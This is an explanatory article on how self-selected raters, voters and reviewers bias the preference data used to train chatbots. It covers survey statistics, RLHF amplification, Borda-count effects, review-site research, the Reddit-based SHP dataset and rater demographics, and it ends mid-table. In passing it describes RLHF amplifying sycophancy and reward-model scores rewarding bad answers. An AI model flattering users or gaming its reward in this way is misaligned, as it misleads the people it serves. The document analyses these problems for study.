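# How a self-selected user base skews crowdsourced feedback and preference data

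## How self-selection gets into feedback data and then into a model

Crowdsourced feedback is judgment that a company or platform collects from many people about its product's output, such as star ratings on a review site, a thumbs-up under a chatbot's answer, or a vote for one of two replies. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, train them first on a large amount of text and then on this kind of feedback, to bring the answers closer to what people want. A rater is anyone whose judgment of an output the company records, whether a paid worker, a volunteer or an ordinary user. The target population is the group whose views the company wants the feedback to represent, such as a product's customers or the adults of a country. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) define it broadly in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment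 in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, as everyone whom an AI system will affect.

Raters are seldom a random sample of the target population. Many are self-selected, meaning that they chose to take part, and their politics, taste or enthusiasm may differ from those of people who did not. Whether this matters for a model depends separately on how far the raters' judgments differ from the population's and on what training does with those judgments. An exact formula gives the size of that difference, and a fairly clean theory explains how training can widen it.

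### Ratings, comparisons and examples

A rating is a score for one output on its own, such as one to five stars or a thumbs up or down. In a comparison, the rater sees two or more outputs for the same request and picks the best. ChatGPT has at times shown users two answers side by side for this purpose, and visitors to Arena, a public website for comparing chatbots, vote the same way. A solicited example is a piece of writing that the company asks a person to produce to demonstrate a good answer.

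Preference data consists of ratings and comparisons. Developers train mostly on comparisons and keep ratings as background information, according to Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of a book on training from human feedback. Examples influence the model more directly. Developers fine-tune the model on them, which means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of data, and the model learns to imitate what the contributors wrote.

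The feedback format probably affects who contributes. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down takes a second, while a written answer may take twenty minutes and require some confidence in one's writing, so the same people are unlikely to provide both. The format also affects what the data means. Lambert points out that the winning answer in a comparison need not be good, only better than the alternatives.

Some companies also treat ordinary behavior as a rating. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained the models behind its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team built models to predict whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes, react to the reply with a heart, give it a thumbs up or down, or write a comment on it.

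### Four points of selection

Selection can happen when people join a platform, when only some of them give feedback, when a few give far more than the rest, and when raters respond to some outputs but skip others. Bias at any one of these points is enough to skew the data.

The skew that comes from who joins a service is the easiest to overlook. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical company that has an AI assistant for high-school students applying to college and asks its customers which answers they find helpful. Most of the customers come from high-income families and would rather read about something other than the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Training therefore steers the assistant away from the subject, and poorer students lose advice they need. Even if every customer voted in good faith,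 the feedback would still be skewed because of who the customers are.

Only some of a platform's users give feedback, and it is hard to tell what the others think. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) gives the example of a user who is satisfied with an answer but doesn't copy it. A developer who counts missing feedback as dislike will misjudge users like this, and one who leaves it out will learn only from the users who give feedback.

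People who give feedback often can skew the data because they supply more of it. Suppose 100 people give feedback, 90 of them once and ten of them twenty times each. The ten supply 200 of the 290 judgments, or 69%. Unless the developer caps or reweights their contributions, training treats each judgment alike, so those ten people have more weight than the other 90 combined.

Selection also applies to the responses, since some are more likely than others to draw any reaction, as *Unbiased Reward Modeling* stresses. For example, users may heart a joke but leave no reaction to a correct unit conversion. The company also selects which conversations it trains on. At Meta, Nie and colleagues capped each character's share of the conversations in their training pool at 3% and made sure that opening exchanges accounted for at least 10%.

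Such decisions make it hard to attribute a skew to the users alone. The same team took its main preference signal from trained annotators because user signals stayed noisy even after heavy filtering. It used predictions of whether a user would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation only to select good replies for fine-tuning. Lambert writes that professional workforces now generate the datasets for the most popular language models, and that as of 2026 no developer of an open model had released its full human preference data along with its collection methods. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much of the feedback for most commercial chatbots came from self-selected users.

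### Why volume does not cure the skew

A popular product gathers millions of judgments, and it is tempting to think that the quirks of individual raters wash out in numbers that large. Random quirks do. A skew does not, and Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an exact account of why:

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

The error is the average opinion among respondents minus the average in the whole population. In the formula, ρ (rho) is the correlation, across the population, between responding and holding the opinion. The share of the population that responds is f, and σ is the standard deviation of the opinion, which measures how much people differ. The formula is an exact algebraic rewriting of the error, so it holds for any sample, however gathered, as long as the recorded opinions are the ones people really hold.

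Meng applies the formula to the 2016 US election, when roughly 231.6 million Americans were eligible to vote. If they split evenly between two candidates and 1% of them, about 2.3 million people, state a preference, the middle term, √(0.99/0.01), is about 9.95 and σ is 0.5. If the correlation is 0.005, the error is 0.005 × 9.95 × 0.5, or about 0.025, so the sample misses by 2.5 percentage points. A random sample of n people has a typical error of 0.5/√n, which is 0.025 when n is 400, so the 2.3 million answers are about as accurate as 400 answers from a random sample.

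If two candidates are equally popular, a correlation of 0.005 between supporting one of them and responding to a survey means that 1.05% of that candidate's supporters respond and 0.95% of the other's. This small difference splits the sample 52.5 to 47.5. In a large survey of the 2016 election, Meng found a correlation of about this size for Donald Trump's voters, who were slightly less likely to report their choice.

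The response rates also show why collecting more answers may not help. Suppose the pollster doubles the rates to 2.1% and 1.9%. The sample is twice as large but still splits 52.5 to 47.5. (In the formula, ρ rises along with f and the two changes cancel.) To reduce the error, the pollster has to weaken the link between opinion and responding, or get answers from so much of the population that the sample can't differ much from it. The margin of error given by the textbook formula does shrink as the sample grows, a problem Meng summarizes as "the bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves." For 2.3 million answers, the formula gives about 0.06 points, when a realistic figure would be 5.

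Official counts of first COVID-19 vaccine doses made it possible to check the accuracy of large surveys. In *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues compared those counts with three American surveys from the first half of 2021. One survey recruited through Facebook and drew about 250,000 responses a week. By mid-May it overestimated uptake by 17 percentage points, even after reweighting by age and gender, and its April estimates were about as accurate as those from a random sample of fewer than ten people. Another surveyed about 1,000 people, recruited by mail from a random sample of addresses, and the official figure fell within its margin of error in ten of eleven rounds. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* reports a similar result in India, where a survey with a median of 25,000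 responses missed the official rate by 37% on average and one with 2,700 missed it by 14%.

These surveys measure a plain fact about each respondent. A chatbot's ratings are messier, which if anything makes the problem worse for the developer. Nobody can compute ρ from the respondents alone, because everyone in the sample responded, and there is no official count of what the public thinks of a chatbot's answers to compare them with. Even ten million thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings give no direct information about how the people who clicked differ from those who did not.

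A large pool of volunteers can still be useful, because the correlation depends on the question as much as on the crowd. Users who lean heavily to one party may judge as well as anyone whether a piece of code runs or a recipe makes sense, so ρ could be close to zero for such questions. It is likely to be further from zero when the same users rate an answer about gun control or immigration.

### From a pool of raters to a trained model

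Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is the standard way of turning preference data into changed behavior. The developer first trains a reward model, a separate model that predicts how much raters will like an output. The usual basis is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. It assigns each answer a score r and makes the chance that a rater prefers X to Y depend only on the gap between the two scores:

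P(X preferred to Y) = exp(r(X)) / (exp(r(X)) + exp(r(Y)))

Training adjusts the scores until the predicted chances fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. If 55% of the choices favor X, its score ends up about 0.20 higher than the other answer's, which is the natural logarithm of 0.55/0.45. In the standard setup, the reward model gets the request and the answers as input but nothing about who the raters are, so it reduces their disagreements to a single score for each answer.

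The developer then trains the language model to give high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting from the original model. The penalty is a safeguard. A reward model is only an approximation of what people like, and unrestrained training on its scores can yield answers that score well and are bad. In symbols, training maximizes the average reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another. The penalty weight β sets how costly it is to drift. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, build their analysis on the known solution to this problem: the best available model gives each answer a probability proportional to its original probability times exp(r/β). With only two possible answers, and a share p of the pool preferring X, this becomes

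odds of X after training = odds of X before × (p/(1 − p))^(1/β)

The exponent 1/β can amplify the effect of a skewed rater pool. Suppose raters in group A prefer answer X 90% of the time and raters in group B prefer it 20% of the time. A pool split evenly between the groups prefers X 55% of the time, while a pool that is three-quarters A prefers it 72.5% of the time (0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 20%). Suppose also that the original model gives the two answers equally often and that β is 0.25, so the exponent is 4. The even pool's odds of 1.22 (0.55/0.45) grow to 2.23, and the trained model gives X about 69% of the time. The skewed pool's odds of 2.64 grow to about 48, and the trained model gives X about 98% of the time. The 17.5-point difference between the pools becomes a difference of about 29 points between the models.

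| Share of group A in the pool | Pool prefers X | Model gives X, β = 1 | Model gives X, β = 0.25 | Model gives X, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 37.5% | 37.5% | 11% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 55% | 55% | 69% | 88% |
| 75% | 72.5% | 72.5% | 98% | 99.99% |

Self-selection does the most harm when it changes which answer the majority prefers. If group A makes up a quarter of the target population but three-quarters of the raters, a model trained on a fair sample at β = 0.25 would answer X 11% of the time, while one trained on the actual raters would do so 98% of the time. When the raters and the target population already favor the same answer, heavy optimization can narrow the gap between the two models in percentage points, because both end up giving that answer nearly 100% of the time and almost never give the minority answer.

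A β of 0.25 is mild compared with the usual range of 0.01 to 0.1 given by Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*. They calculate that at 0.1, an 80/20 split of opinion becomes 99.9999% against 0.0001%. Their result also covers direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular method that trains on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Xiao and colleagues use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which the minority's preference almost disappears.

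These results describe where training heads, but real runs may not get there because developers often stop early. Reward models also tend to overfit the comparisons they learned from, and Xiao and colleagues allow that β may then partly correct for badly calibrated scores, which would make its distorting effect fairly small. The original model also affects the result. If it gives X only 20% of the time before training, then at β = 0.25 the skewed pool raises that to 92%, and the even pool to only 36%. A slant in the finished model may therefore come from its original training text as well as from its raters, so one cannot work out the shares from its answers alone.

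Slocum and colleagues acknowledge that exaggerating the majority preference can reduce noise when raters disagree because some of them made mistakes. They cite a 37% rate of disagreement in one widely used dataset and think much of it is random. But the formula exaggerates the majority in the same way whether raters disagree by mistake or because their values differ.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) extends the point from the two-answer case to any trait of an answer: if the trait is more common among the original model's high-reward outputs, stronger optimization makes it more common overall. Raters' preference for flattery or for one party's vocabulary would pass into the model this way. A similar pattern appears elsewhere in machine learning. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites image classifiers that linked men and women to certain activities more strongly than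 their training data did.

### Pooled choices as a Borda count

Pooling has a further effect when there are more than two possible answers. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that when people with different preferences supply the comparisons, a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks the answers by their Borda count. Under this old voting rule, a voter's last choice gets no points, the next one up gets one point, and so on, and the candidate with the most points wins. In feedback data, the equivalent of an answer's Borda count is its average chance of beating the other answers. The proof assumes unlimited data and evenly drawn pairs, so real reward models tend toward this ranking but may not match it exactly.

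Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters. Four rank the candidates ABC, four ACB, nine BCA, four CAB and two CBA. The Borda count gives C 25 points, B 24 and A 20. C wins with six first places, the fewest of the three, because most other voters put it second. An instant runoff on the same ballots would elect A.

Something similar can happen to a chatbot's style. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives a made-up case in which a third of users strongly want long summaries, a third strongly want short ones, and a third mildly prefer medium length. Medium wins the Borda count, although either of the other lengths would satisfy users more on average. The paper also gives a real example from a Pew survey that asked 5,101 Americans about buying an electric car. "Not too likely" came first by Borda count, although Republicans,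 Democrats and the unaffiliated each ranked it only second or third.

Comparisons put minorities with strong views at a disadvantage because they record which answer someone prefers but not how much it matters to them. In the college assistant example, suppose 80% of users have high incomes, and a mention of the Pell Grant causes each of them one unit of annoyance but gives each low-income user 20 units of benefit. The average user gains 3.2 units from the mention. But the comparisons still run 80 to 20 against it, and at β = 0.25 a model that was initially equally likely to mention the grant or leave it out would end up mentioning it less than 1% of the time. If people choose with some randomness, a stronger preference does produce more consistent choices, but a user who badly needs the information can at most choose it every time.

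Siththaranjan and colleagues do not conclude that intensity should simply count for more, and they warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences "could be quite dangerous." They also show that the Borda ranking agrees with average benefit when people's differences behave like random noise of the same kind for every answer. When that condition fails, no method can reliably recover the average benefit from anonymous comparisons, however many there are. Recovering it requires some information about who made which choice. The bridging algorithm of X's Community Notes relies on this kind of information to favor items liked by people who usually disagree.

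Self-selection can reduce this problem or make it worse. People who care more may well respond more. If the low-income students were five times as likely to give feedback as their richer classmates, they would supply 56% of the comparisons and the grant would win. The data would then reflect some of the strength of feeling that individual comparisons leave out. But self-selection gives extra weight to anyone who cares enough to respond, whether they need financial aid or want every answer to flatter their party, and it gives none to people who never joined the platform.

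The choice of items matters again here, because an answer's Borda count depends on which answers it was compared with. Shirali and colleagues construct a case with two equally large groups and three answers. Raising the third answer's share of the comparison set from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two, even with infinite data and no change in anyone's opinion.

Finally, a Borda count gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. In the election with 23 voters, B loses to C by one point. The nine voters whose first choice is B have C as their true second choice. If two of them rank C last instead, C drops to 23 points, A rises to 22, and B wins with 24. Volunteers who came because they feel strongly about the outcome have more reason to do this than paid raters working through a queue, who have little.

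## Product reviews and site votes: what research on reputation systems found

For more than twenty years, economists and marketing researchers have studied the ratings that customers volunteer to online shops. They have an advantage over anyone studying chatbot feedback, because they can sometimes use sales records, private surveys and experiments to learn what customers thought when they left no rating. Bondi and Rossi (2026), in *Online Reviews*, survey this literature and treat the decision to write a review as a separate stage in producing a rating. Some of this research applies directly to AI, because developers have used votes from public websites as training data for language models.

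### The J-shaped distribution

A chart of the star ratings for a typical Amazon product looks roughly like the letter J, with a small bump at one star, a dip in the middle and a tall peak at five. Hu, Pavlou and Zhang (2007), in *Why do Online Product Reviews have a J-shaped Distribution?*, found this shape in about 4.25 million reviews of books, DVDs and videos. In each category, 72% to 78% of ratings were four or five stars. Among products with at least 20 reviews, about 90% failed a statistical test for having a single peak.

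Hu and colleagues attribute the shape to two kinds of selection. People buy what they expect to like, so those who would dislike a product rarely review it (purchasing bias). Buyers with mild opinions mostly don't write reviews (under-reporting bias).

A made-up example shows how the two combine. Suppose 1,000 people would rate a product as in the first row below if they all tried it. The share who buy it rises with the rating they would give, from 30% of the one-star group to 70% of the five-star group. Among buyers, 40% of those who would give it one or five stars write a review, compared with 10% of those who would give it two or four stars and 5% of those who would give it three.

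| | 1 star | 2 stars | 3 stars | 4 stars | 5 stars | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100 | 200 | 400 | 200 | 100 | 3.00 |
| Buyers | 30 | 80 | 200 | 120 | 70 | 3.24 |
| Reviewers | 12 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 28 | 3.51 |

In this example, three stars is the most common opinion in the population but one of the rarest ratings among the reviews. Fans and critics are equally likely to post a review, but most buyers with strong opinions are fans, so the lack of reviews from buyers with moderate opinions still accounts for about half of the rise in the average rating.

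Hu and colleagues asked 66 students to listen to a randomly chosen music CD and rate it on a site that resembled Amazon's, to see what ratings look like when everyone gives one. Sixty did, and their average was 3.12 stars, against 3.54 on Amazon. More than 90% of them gave two, three or four stars, compared with less than 40% of Amazon's reviewers. Students with stronger feelings about the CD were also more willing to post a review. The experiment was small and used one CD, which the students had neither chosen nor bought, so it can't separate the bias in who buys from the bias in who reviews. The students may also have had different taste in music from Amazon's customers.

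People who review a lot may be less affected by the second bias, the tendency to review mainly after an extreme experience. Columbia Business School reports on research by Schoenmueller, Netzer and Stahl, who found that reviewers who cover many products are less selective about what they review and better represent consumers' preferences. This complicates the case for capping prolific raters, because a cap may discard some of the ratings this bias affects least.

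### Early reviewers

Many people who buy a book in its first week are fans of the author. Li and Hitt (2007), in *Self Selection and Information Role of Online Product Reviews*, looked for its effect on ratings in about 135,000 Amazon reviews of 2,203 hardbacks. The running average rating fell over time for 71% of the books and rose for 18%. The best-fitting curve for the whole sample starts at about 4.31 stars and falls toward 3.89, with half of the drop in the first four and a half weeks.

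Reviews from the author's friends could produce the same pattern, so Li and Hitt dropped each book's first five reviews and got almost identical results. Ratings were also more likely to decline for authors who had published more books, which fits the self-selection explanation, since those authors have more fans waiting.

For 427 of the books, the average rating fell below its long-run level before recovering. The dip typically lasted from week 6 to week 19 and was about 0.16 stars deep. Li and Hitt think the fans' praise persuaded other people to buy, and that these buyers were disappointed and gave ratings below the long-run average. If shoppers had fully allowed for who the early reviewers were, they would not have been misled.

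A new chatbot's first users are probably unusual in a similar way. Li and Hitt point out that early adopters of software can be more tolerant of faults than other people or more sensitive to them, so it is harder to guess whether these users' feedback will be too positive or too negative.

### Dissatisfied customers who stay silent

Nosko and Tadelis found in a 2015 study that eBay buyers complain much more often than they leave a negative rating. They proposed dividing a seller's positive ratings by all of the seller's sales, instead of by the number of ratings. Suppose two sellers make 1,000 sales each, and one gets 600 positive ratings and five negative while the other gets 400 and three. Both are about 99% positive on the usual measure, but they score 60% and 40% on the new one. In a randomized experiment, eBay ranked sellers who did well on the new measure higher in some buyers' search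 results, and those buyers were more likely to shop on eBay again.

It is hard to know what it means when one buyer leaves no rating, just as it is when a chatbot user reads an answer and doesn't copy it. Hundreds of unrated sales are informative if similar buyers rate one seller more often than another. eBay can compare these rates because it records every sale, including those that nobody rated.

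Some groups are also more likely than others to stay silent. *Gender rating gap in online reviews*, by Bayerl, Dover and colleagues, covers 1.2 billion observations from five platforms, as well as two lab studies. It found that women gave higher average ratings than men, although their actual attitudes were generally similar. In a companion article, *Behind-the-Paper*, the researchers explain that satisfied women and men are about equally likely to post a review, but dissatisfied women are less likely to post one than dissatisfied men. They think the likely reason is fear of a hostile reaction. A site with equal numbers of male and female customers could therefore still get most of its negative reviews from men.

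### When and how the site asks

The mix of reviewers changes with the day of the week. Bayerl, Schoenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *The Weekend Effect in Online Reviews*, analyzed about 400 million reviews from 33 platforms, including Amazon, Yelp and Glassdoor. At weekends, the share of five-star ratings was 3% lower in relative terms, and the share of one- to three-star ratings was 6% higher, even though people tend to be in a better mood then.

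Most of the difference between weekend and weekday ratings came from who was writing. People who reviewed at weekends gave lower ratings on average than those who reviewed only on weekdays. They also had fewer friends on the platforms and mentioned other people less. This selection effect is small, and a company would be unlikely to look for it. It also appeared when the researchers randomly varied the day they asked people for reviews.

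Asking more customers for reviews partly solves the problem of customers staying silent. *Ask More, Hear Less* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) cites earlier experiments and field studies in which requests brought in customers with moderate experiences and made ratings less extreme. But it also cites a comparison across four large retailers in which ratings prompted by email were up to half a star higher than unprompted ones.

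Chen and colleagues studied reviews on Steam, a large online store for PC games. In October 2019, Steam began asking players for a review, apparently after about three hours of play, and daily reviews across the store rose from about 17,000 to about 70,000. Using 21.6 million reviews of 315 games, the researchers compared reviews written just above and just below the three-hour mark, before and after the change. After the change, there were 4.25 times as many reviews just above the mark as just below it. The gap between the two sides in the share of positive reviews also grew by 6.6 percentage points.

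The prompted ratings were slower to reflect changes in a game. Chen and colleagues measured those changes by the reviews of players in their first two hours. Before the prompt was introduced, when the positive share among those players moved by 10 points in a month, the share among players just past the three-hour mark moved by about 7.3 points. Afterwards it moved by 1.8 points. Among players just below the mark, the movement fell much less, from 8.1 points to 6.4.

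The reviews still contained the information after the prompt was introduced, because having more of them reduced random noise, which roughly made up for the weaker response of each one. The practical danger is keeping an old alarm threshold. A rating label with fixed boundaries responded to 42% of downturns just above the mark before the prompt, but only 12% after it. A chatbot company that adds a feedback prompt and keeps its old threshold could fail to notice that an update had made the model worse. The prompt also reaches only people who are still there after three hours, so it can't recover the opinions of those who quit in the first ten minutes.

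### Politically motivated reviews

Politics can lead people to review businesses they have never used. KPBS (2017) reported that Yelp, a review site for local businesses, used staff and software to filter negative reviews aimed at Donald Trump's restaurants and hotels. Comet Ping Pong, a pizzeria in Washington, faced hostility from the other political side after a false conspiracy theory linked it to leading Democrats.

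Such campaigns are commonly called review bombing. Rutgers' *Dr. Will Payne Examines Consequences of Review Bombing* (2024) describes a study in which Payne used Yelp data from 2004 to 2021 to map where reviewers of controversial businesses came from and how this shifted over time. Yelp's moderators often removed supportive reviews by locals along with hostile ones by people far away, according to News Minimalist's *Study finds review bombing can benefit businesses during political controversies*. Google, by contrast, rarely removes political reviews.

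The rating that remains therefore depends on the company's decisions as well as on its reviewers. In October 2024, Yelp stopped accepting reviews of a McDonald's in Pennsylvania where Trump had held a campaign event. Rutgers' *Not All “Review Bombing” Is Bad for Business* notes that Yelp has also used search filters and its own announcements to support Black-owned, women-owned and LGBTQ-inclusive businesses, while it bars reviewers from making political statements unless they also describe a customer experience.

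These cases show that ideology can move ratings in either direction. They are weaker evidence about everyday ratings, because moderators can see the sudden burst of a review bomb, but there would be no burst if one party's supporters were just slightly more likely to rate every week.

### How early votes influence later ones

On many sites, people see the current score before they vote, so their opinions aren't independent of each other. In 2013, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, in *Social influence bias*, tested how much the score influences votes on a news site similar to Reddit, where users vote comments up or down. Over five months, they took 101,281 comments and randomly gave some an artificial up-vote and others a down-vote, leaving the rest alone as a control group.

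Compared with comments in the control group, up-voted comments were 32% more likely to get an up-vote from the next person who saw them, and their final scores were 25% higher on average, MIT News reported. Down-votes had no such lasting effect. They attracted some further down-votes, but other users corrected them.

The fake vote may have led to more votes by attracting different voters or by changing what the same voters did. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, says the team found little evidence that it attracted different voters and some evidence that it changed people's opinions. So herding is a separate problem from self-selection, but it can make self-selection worse. If the first few voters are unusual, as Li and Hitt's early reviewers were, later voters who would have disagreed with them may vote the same way.

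The size of the effect also depended on the subject. Muchnik and colleagues found herding toward positive scores in politics, culture and society, and business, but not in IT, economics, general news or "fun". It is unclear why economics differed from business, and other researchers who commented on the study called for more research on why the topics differ.

### From Reddit votes to training labels

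The Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP), intended for training reward models, turns votes like these into preference data. It contains 385,563 pairs of comments from 18 subreddits, Reddit's topic forums. Each pair consists of two replies to the same question and a label showing which one Reddit users preferred. A comment's score is its up-votes minus its down-votes, plus one.

The dataset includes a pair of comments only if the later one has the higher score, because an older comment has had more time to collect votes. Suppose one cook answers a question at noon and another at three o'clock. If the noon answer has 40 points and the later one 60, the pair is included, with the later answer labeled as preferred. If the scores are reversed, the pair is left out, because the noon answer may be better or may just have had more time to collect votes.

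This rule is a sensible control for posting time, but other selection effects remain:

- **The voters.** Reddit's users are disproportionately male and from developed, Western, English-speaking countries. Stanford warns that the users of these subreddits do not represent the broader population, and it has no demographic data for each forum.
- **The posts.** The team began with each subreddit's 1,000 highest-scoring posts and searched for similar ones, so the questions are mostly ones that resemble what the community already liked.
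- **The comments.** Both comments in a pair need a score of at least two. An opinion that the community voted down doesn't appear even as the losing answer, and a reward model has to guess how to score it.
- **The weight of each audience.** One post can supply many pairs, in theory up to 1,225 from 50 comments. Stanford suggests a limit on the number of pairs per post to prevent overfitting.

Herding also remains a problem, and Stanford cites the experiment by Muchnik and colleagues as a reason for caution. Suppose two equally good comments would each end up with 40 points, but the later one gets an early up-vote from a friend. If the effect is the same size as in the experiment, that comment finishes with about 50 points and becomes the "preferred" answer. Stanford advises considering training only on pairs in which one score is at least twice the other, which would exclude this pair. That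 filter would not correct for a skewed audience, however, because a forum whose members mostly agree will produce many lopsided scores.

This matters more in some forums than in others. About a quarter of the pairs come from two forums on cooking and baking, where the voters' politics should make little difference. Another 11% come from r/changemyview, where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A high score there partly reflects which arguments Reddit's users find persuasive, and a reward model trained on those pairs learns to treat that persuasiveness as helpfulness.

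Stanford trained two preference models, called SteamSHP, on this data and on a set of comparisons from Anthropic. The larger model picks the preferred answer 72.8% of the time on the test data. This figure can't reveal a political or cultural slant, because the test data comes from the same voters as the training data, and learning their biases would raise the model's score. Measuring the model's values would require comparing its scores with the judgments of people outside Reddit, or giving it matched answers that differ only in their politics.

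People who reuse such data can add their own assumptions. A reformatted version of SHP on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, converts votes into quality scores from 1 to 10. It gives every preferred comment at least a 5, on the assumption that any up-voted answer is decent, and a 10 if its Reddit score is above 78. But Stanford notes that Reddit scores are relative, because comments in busier forums get more votes. A mediocre answer in a large forum can therefore get a higher quality score than an excellent one in a small forum.

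### What should carry over to chatbots

People with mild opinions are also likely to be underrepresented in chatbot feedback, since giving it takes effort and seldom brings the user any reward. So are people who were disappointed and left. Timing and prompts probably affect chatbot feedback too, although the size of these effects could be quite different for a free chatbot than for a game that people paid for.

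Enthusiasm matters less when the feedback consists of comparisons. A fan who would give every answer an extra star adds the same amount to both sides, so the extra star cancels out in the Bradley–Terry formula. The inflated averages of product reviews are therefore mainly a concern for developers who train on single ratings such as thumbs or hearts. Comparisons still reflect differences in taste, so if the people who stay with a chatbot prefer longer answers than those who left, or answers closer to one party's views, their comparisons will favor such answers.

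Herding should matter little when users rate in private and never see other people's scores, though it remains in any training data taken from public votes. Fear of a hostile reaction should also be weaker, because chatbot users rate in private and are not rating a person. On Airbnb, Fradkin and colleagues found in 2017 that 20% of guests who privately said they would not recommend their host still gave a favorable public rating.

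Later buyers can also partly correct inflated product reviews, a check that chatbot feedback may lack. When fans overpraise a book, other people buy it, and their disappointed reviews bring the average down. A chatbot trained to please its fans could instead drive other users away, leaving an even narrower group to provide the next round of feedback. Testing whether this happens would require data on the people who left.

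Shoppers can also make some allowance for biased reviews. Hu and colleagues predicted sales better from the spread and peaks of the ratings, together with the price, than from the average rating alone, and they took this as a sign that shoppers look beyond the average. Li and Hitt's disappointed buyers suggest that shoppers don't fully correct for the bias. In the standard setup, a reward model is trained to fit the labels as they are, with no correction for bias. The people who later use the chatbot can't correct for it either, because they see the answer but not the votes that shaped it.

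## Paid raters: who they are, and what changes when they are swapped

Many developers hire raters, which removes one source of bias found in product reviews. A contractor paid by the hour rates whatever answer comes up next, including ones they have no strong feelings about. But people still decide whether to sign up for this work, and companies then choose among those who do.

### What companies have published

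Some of the fullest descriptions of raters come from OpenAI's early papers. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) includes a survey of 21 labelers, who had varied backgrounds but were more likely to be White and American. The survey was optional, so its results also depend on who chose to answer. OpenAI hired 56 contractors for *WebGPT* (2021), which trained a model to answer questions using a web browser. Most had at least an undergraduate degree, and five supplied about half of the data, so a few people can provide much of the data in a paid pool, as they can in a volunteer one.

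OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, using the work of about 40 contractors hired through the hiring platform Upwork and the data company Scale AI. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that applicants took a screening test because OpenAI wanted people who were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups and good at spotting harmful outputs. These criteria suit the job, but they select raters partly by their judgment of what is harmful, which political groups disagree about.

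According to the summary in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus et al., 2023), OpenAI's contractors were mostly young, Southeast Asian or White, and college-educated, and almost none were 65 or older. OpenAI also hired a separate group of labelers who produced no training data, to see whether the model suited people other than the raters who helped train it. This check can detect preferences peculiar to one small team, but not a bias shared by most people who do this work.

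Outsiders know less about the raters behind newer models. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) reviewed public documentation for the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, Gemma and Qwen model families. The companies mostly explained how raters recorded their preferences. They gave few details about how they selected and trained raters, or how raters' backgrounds might have influenced the data. It is also hard to generalize across companies because some hire raters through vendors, while others, such as xAI with its "tutors", employ them directly.

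### The politics of crowdworkers

Academic samples give some idea of who signs up for online rating work. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific, a platform where people take part in research for pay. The team aimed for political balance, but about 54% of the participants placed themselves on the liberal side, 27% in the center and 19% on the conservative side.

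About 26% of the German participants named the Greens as their party, and 11% named the center-right CDU/CSU. In the federal election of February 2025, a month after the data collection ended, the Greens won 11.6% of the vote and the CDU/CSU 28.5%. Age probably explains some of this skew, because 44% of the whole sample was between 18 and 30 and only 4% was over 60. One sample from one platform can't establish the politics of commercial raters, who may come from other countries and go through different screening.

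*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) is one of the few public collections of preference data with detailed information about the raters. It covers 1,500 people in 75 countries, all recruited through Prolific. They completed a survey about themselves and the AI behavior they wanted, and most then talked with some of 21 language models and rated the replies. According to *PRISM-X* (2026), the team recruited 300 people each in the United States and Britain to match the census on age, gender and ethnicity, and ran 33 other country studies with balanced numbers of men and women where possible.

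Even so, the PRISM team says that the dataset skews White, educated and Western, and that its participants are active internet users who chose this task. Quotas set how many young women or older men take part, but not which ones sign up. For the same reason, adjusting for age and gender did not fix the Facebook vaccine survey. PRISM also has no record of its participants' politics, so researchers cannot use it to compare left-wing and right-wing raters directly.

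### Matching models to opinion polls

Santurkar and colleagues looked for a slant in the finished models. They put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 US polls by the Pew Research Center to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. They recorded the probability that each model assigned to each answer option, then compared those probabilities with the answers of the American public and of 60 groups within it, such as conservatives, Catholics and people over 65.

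Their score accounts for how far apart two answers are, so that "a great deal" is closer to "a fair amount" than to "not at all". For one question with N options in order:

alignment = 1 − distance/(N − 1)

The distance is the smallest amount of probability that has to move to turn one set of answers into the other, multiplied by the number of steps it moves. The final score is the average over all questions, and 1 is a perfect match.

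Suppose 40% of the public chooses the first of four options, 30% the second, 20% the third and 10% the fourth. A model that always picks the first option is at a distance of 1.0 from the public and scores 0.67. A model that spreads its probability evenly over all four is at a distance of 0.5 and scores 0.83, although it favors no opinion. A model can therefore score badly either because its answers favor different options than the public does or because they are too concentrated on one option.

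The table gives scores by political ideology for two pairs of models. In each pair, the first model was not trained on human feedback, as far as Santurkar and colleagues could tell from public information, and the second was.

| Group | OpenAI davinci | OpenAI text-davinci-003 | Change | AI21 j1-grande | AI21 j1-grande-v2-beta | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
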